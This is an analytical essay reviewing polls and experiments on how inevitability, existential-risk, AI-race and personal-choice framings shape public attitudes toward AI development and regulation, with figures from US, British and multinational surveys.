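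This experiment suggests that calling a harm inevitable can turn people against a technology. But these managers could avoid the harm by rejecting the AI. Someone who believes that AI itself is inevitable sees no such option and might react quite differently. The essays were real articles from business magazines and differed in other ways besides their fatalism, so other parts of their arguments may have caused some of the effect.

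Other experiments made people feel that they were losing control. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) tested how people reacted to descriptions of officials using AI. When the descriptions emphasised the risks of delegating tasks, such as becoming dependent on AI or being unable to contest its decisions, people felt a much greater loss of control, and 66% to 71% of them wanted less AI in government. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who learned that campaigns were using AI to deceive voters also felt less personal control, and were more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use.

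People who feel they are losing control don't necessarily become resigned. In both experiments, they wanted more restrictions. But the researchers had told them about risks without saying that a loss of control was inevitable.

The largest experiments test whether talk of human extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, as O'Sullivan and many other critics believe. *Nature*'s editors made this complaint in 2023, as did some of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, but neither group had measured the effect. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw either no headlines or five news headlines on one topic: existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation,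 or AI's benefits.

The headlines about existential risk increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Belief that AI could cause such harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, although the second increase could easily be due to chance after correction for the number of tests. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered ratings of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which comes close to supporting the critics, but the third experiment did not replicate this result. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

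This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence against the critics' full claim, which also covers legislators with limited time and funders with limited budgets. A reader can worry about both dangers at once, but a foundation that spends money on one has less to spend on the other.

### Do people come to like what they expect?

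Psychologists have tested how apparent inevitability affects opinion on topics other than AI. In a study published in 2002, Aaron Kay and colleagues surveyed 288 people before the American presidential election of 2000 and varied how likely each candidate's victory appeared. Democrats and Republicans found a candidate more desirable the more likely he seemed to win, even if he belonged to the other party, but people with no party did not. In a second experiment, 203 students found a large rise in tuition fees less undesirable when it seemed more likely. Kay and colleagues concluded that people rationalise outcomes they expect, but only if they care about them.

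Kristin Laurin (2018) found that people rationalise even more once an expected change takes effect. She compared attitudes in the days just before and after three real changes. People in San Francisco grew more favourable to a ban on plastic water bottles, and Americans grew more favourable to Donald Trump's presidency. In Ontario, after a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers remembered having smoked less in those places. None had had time to learn much about the effects of the changes.

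Opponents of AGI might conclude that they should act before it arrives, because some of their supporters will accept it soon afterwards. But Laurin measured changes over a few days, so we don't know how long such acceptance lasts or whether people would still accept AGI after losing a job.

Telling people that a change is certain can increase their support for it, while telling them it is only probable can reduce it. In 2012 Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told people about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. Compared with a comparison group, people who read that the new limit would definitely come into force supported it more, and those who read that it would probably come into force, but might not, supported it less. If people react to AI in the same way, "nobody can stop this" might weaken opposition, while "this will happen unless somebody stops it" might strengthen it.

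That comparison is limited because speed limits and election results are specific, whereas "AI is inevitable" could refer to a better chatbot next year or to the end of paid work. People may rationalise the first without accepting the second. Most people have also heard confident experts disagree about AI, so they may never become certain enough for the effect to appear.

There is also little sign that people have come to like the AI they expect. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people rated how likely various developments were within ten years and how good they would be, on scales where zero is neutral and 100 is the maximum. AI that "can no longer be controlled by humans" scored 18 for likelihood and −46 for desirability. Misuse by criminals scored 68 and −66, so one of the developments people most expected was also the one they disliked most. But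 they might have judged the same developments even more harshly if they had thought them unlikely. Only an experiment that varies how certain the developments seem could test this.

### What people want and what they think possible

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% said so in a poll published in October, while 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% too slow. Earlier in the year, the share was 59% in a January poll (cited in RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), 63% in February (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and 71% in May (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). These figures don't show a trend, because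 the pollsters offered different answer choices. Pew, for example, let people say they were not sure, and 16% did.

Americans would rather slow or regulate AI than stop it altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that they preferred compulsory safety standards to both no regulation and a ban. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, but Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival.

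The answer also depends on what kind of AI people are asked about. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which has called for a ban on superintelligence, most Americans thought that developers should either never build expert-level AI or build it only after confirming that people can control it. Fewer than one in ten were fully in favour of developing it.

These polls mostly ask what people want, not what they think is possible. The January poll came closest to asking about possibility, with 36% confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, down from 39% in 2023. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* concludes that Americans see AI's expansion as "all but inevitable", citing a survey in which 63% said AI products made them nervous and the same share expected to use AI tools more. But people can expect to use AI more themselves and still think that a government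 could slow its development.

Voters also disagree about who should be in charge of AI development. In a Fox News poll, men and voters over 65 wanted Congress to take control, while women and younger voters preferred to let the industry monitor itself.

The best recent evidence from outside the United States comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals in a conjoint experiment, which randomly varied whether each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

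Safety had the largest effect on people's choices. They chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44% of the time. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but only about a quarter as strongly. The preference for safety was clear in every country except China, where it was too small to distinguish from chance. Support for international rules was weakest in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most for slowing AI. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

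Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that policy in the leading AI powers does not match what citizens want, particularly in the United States. That is a reasonable reading of people's priorities, but it is easy to choose between two hypothetical proposals, and these did not mention the possible downsides of safety, such as higher prices or a later cure for a disease.

Public opinion may also have little effect on policy if people care more about other subjects. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries, people considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). When voters don't think a subject is urgent, politicians can more easily follow lobbyists and officials. Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 people and found that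 messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public. They tested messages but did not measure whether anyone later wrote to a politician or joined a march. Their results also predate the autumn of 2026, when leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown and data centres became a prominent subject in American election campaigns. Extinction may seem less remote to voters when the people building AI warn about it.

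### Does talk of a race help to cause one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if no race is under way. They argued that leaders who believe there is a race will be more tempted to cut corners on safety and more likely to treat other countries as threats, which makes it harder to discuss shared risks. If enough leaders act on that belief, they create the race they feared. *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) similarly urged the United States to combine competition with cooperation.

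One objection is that talk of an AI race may be accurate. AI companies do compete for customers and researchers, and the American and Chinese governments do want to lead. If a rival is already racing, a government that avoids the word "race" gains nothing and may prepare too late. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that the talk partly reflects real changes in strategy, so they and their critics disagree mainly about how much the language itself adds to the competition.

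In the invented game of racing and holding back, changing the language makes no difference when the loss from a disaster is 10, because each side races anyway. But when the loss is 20, talk of a race might lower one side's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back from 60% to 50%. That is below the 56% it needs to hold back itself, so it would start to race, although neither the technology nor its rival had changed. Race language therefore matters most when both sides fear a disaster and are unsure of each other.

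Leaders can also be wrong about who is ahead. In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was well ahead, but Kennedy's government still greatly enlarged the American missile force. The public may be making a similar mistake about AI. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% of Americans think China is more advanced in AI and only 12% think the United States is, although the strongest public models are American.

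In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arms-race messages on 2,000 American adults, and published the results in 2019 in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. One group read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. A second read Elon Musk's warning that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, a third read a similar warning from Stephen Hawking that appealed to common humanity, and a fourth read no article. Everyone then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China.

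Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, which was to reduce support for military investment. Zhang and Dafoe report a 27% fall without explaining the unit, and they call it slight in the summary of GovAI's report. None of the messages clearly changed support for cooperation. The experiment is a poor test of race language because all four groups, including the one that read no article, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Testing Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument would require a group that read nothing about a race.

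Zhang and Dafoe also found almost no correlation (−0.05) between people's views on investing and on cooperating, so many people evidently saw no conflict between the two. This may explain why later polls seem to disagree. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competitive race. But in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The two results are compatible because RAND asked how important American leadership was, while Change Research made people choose between leadership and safety, and Americans can value both but value safety more.

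Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, however, were mostly worried about the people who, unlike voters, decide how fast the laboratories work. Nobody can randomly assign presidents and chief executives to hear different stories, so the evidence about them will probably always come from interviews, memoirs and documents.

### When "it is our choice" promises too much

Telling people that AI's course is their choice has better experimental support than telling them it is fixed, though the evidence comes from other subjects. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies, covering 27,372 people, of messages that try to frighten people into changing their attitudes or behaviour. Most of the messages were about health. They had a modest effect on average, and a larger one when they also told people that they could do something about the danger. Campaigners who warn about AI therefore have good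 reason to suggest a remedy as well.

But smokers can stop smoking, while most people have very little influence over how fast AI develops. People also tend to overestimate their control. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer sold one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers and later asked to buy them back. Workers who had chosen their own ticket wanted $8.67 on average, while those who had been assigned one wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. A citizen who chooses a chatbot from the company with the best reputation, or a minister who signs a declaration on human control, may similarly overestimate how much they have done.

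Talk of choice can also shift attention from those with the most power to those with the least. In the 2000s the oil company BP ran advertisements encouraging people to calculate their carbon footprints. Individuals can reduce their emissions, but BP had far more control over what it produced than they did. An AI company that says society must decide how people use AI may be right, but its decision about when to train the next model will affect the pace of AI development much more than its customers' habits will.

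A more accurate message would name a specific decision and the people who can affect it. A voter in California can help decide whether the state strengthens SB 53, but has almost no say in when a Chinese company trains its next model. Such a message is less stirring than telling people the future is in their hands, and nobody has yet tested whether it would lead more of them to act.
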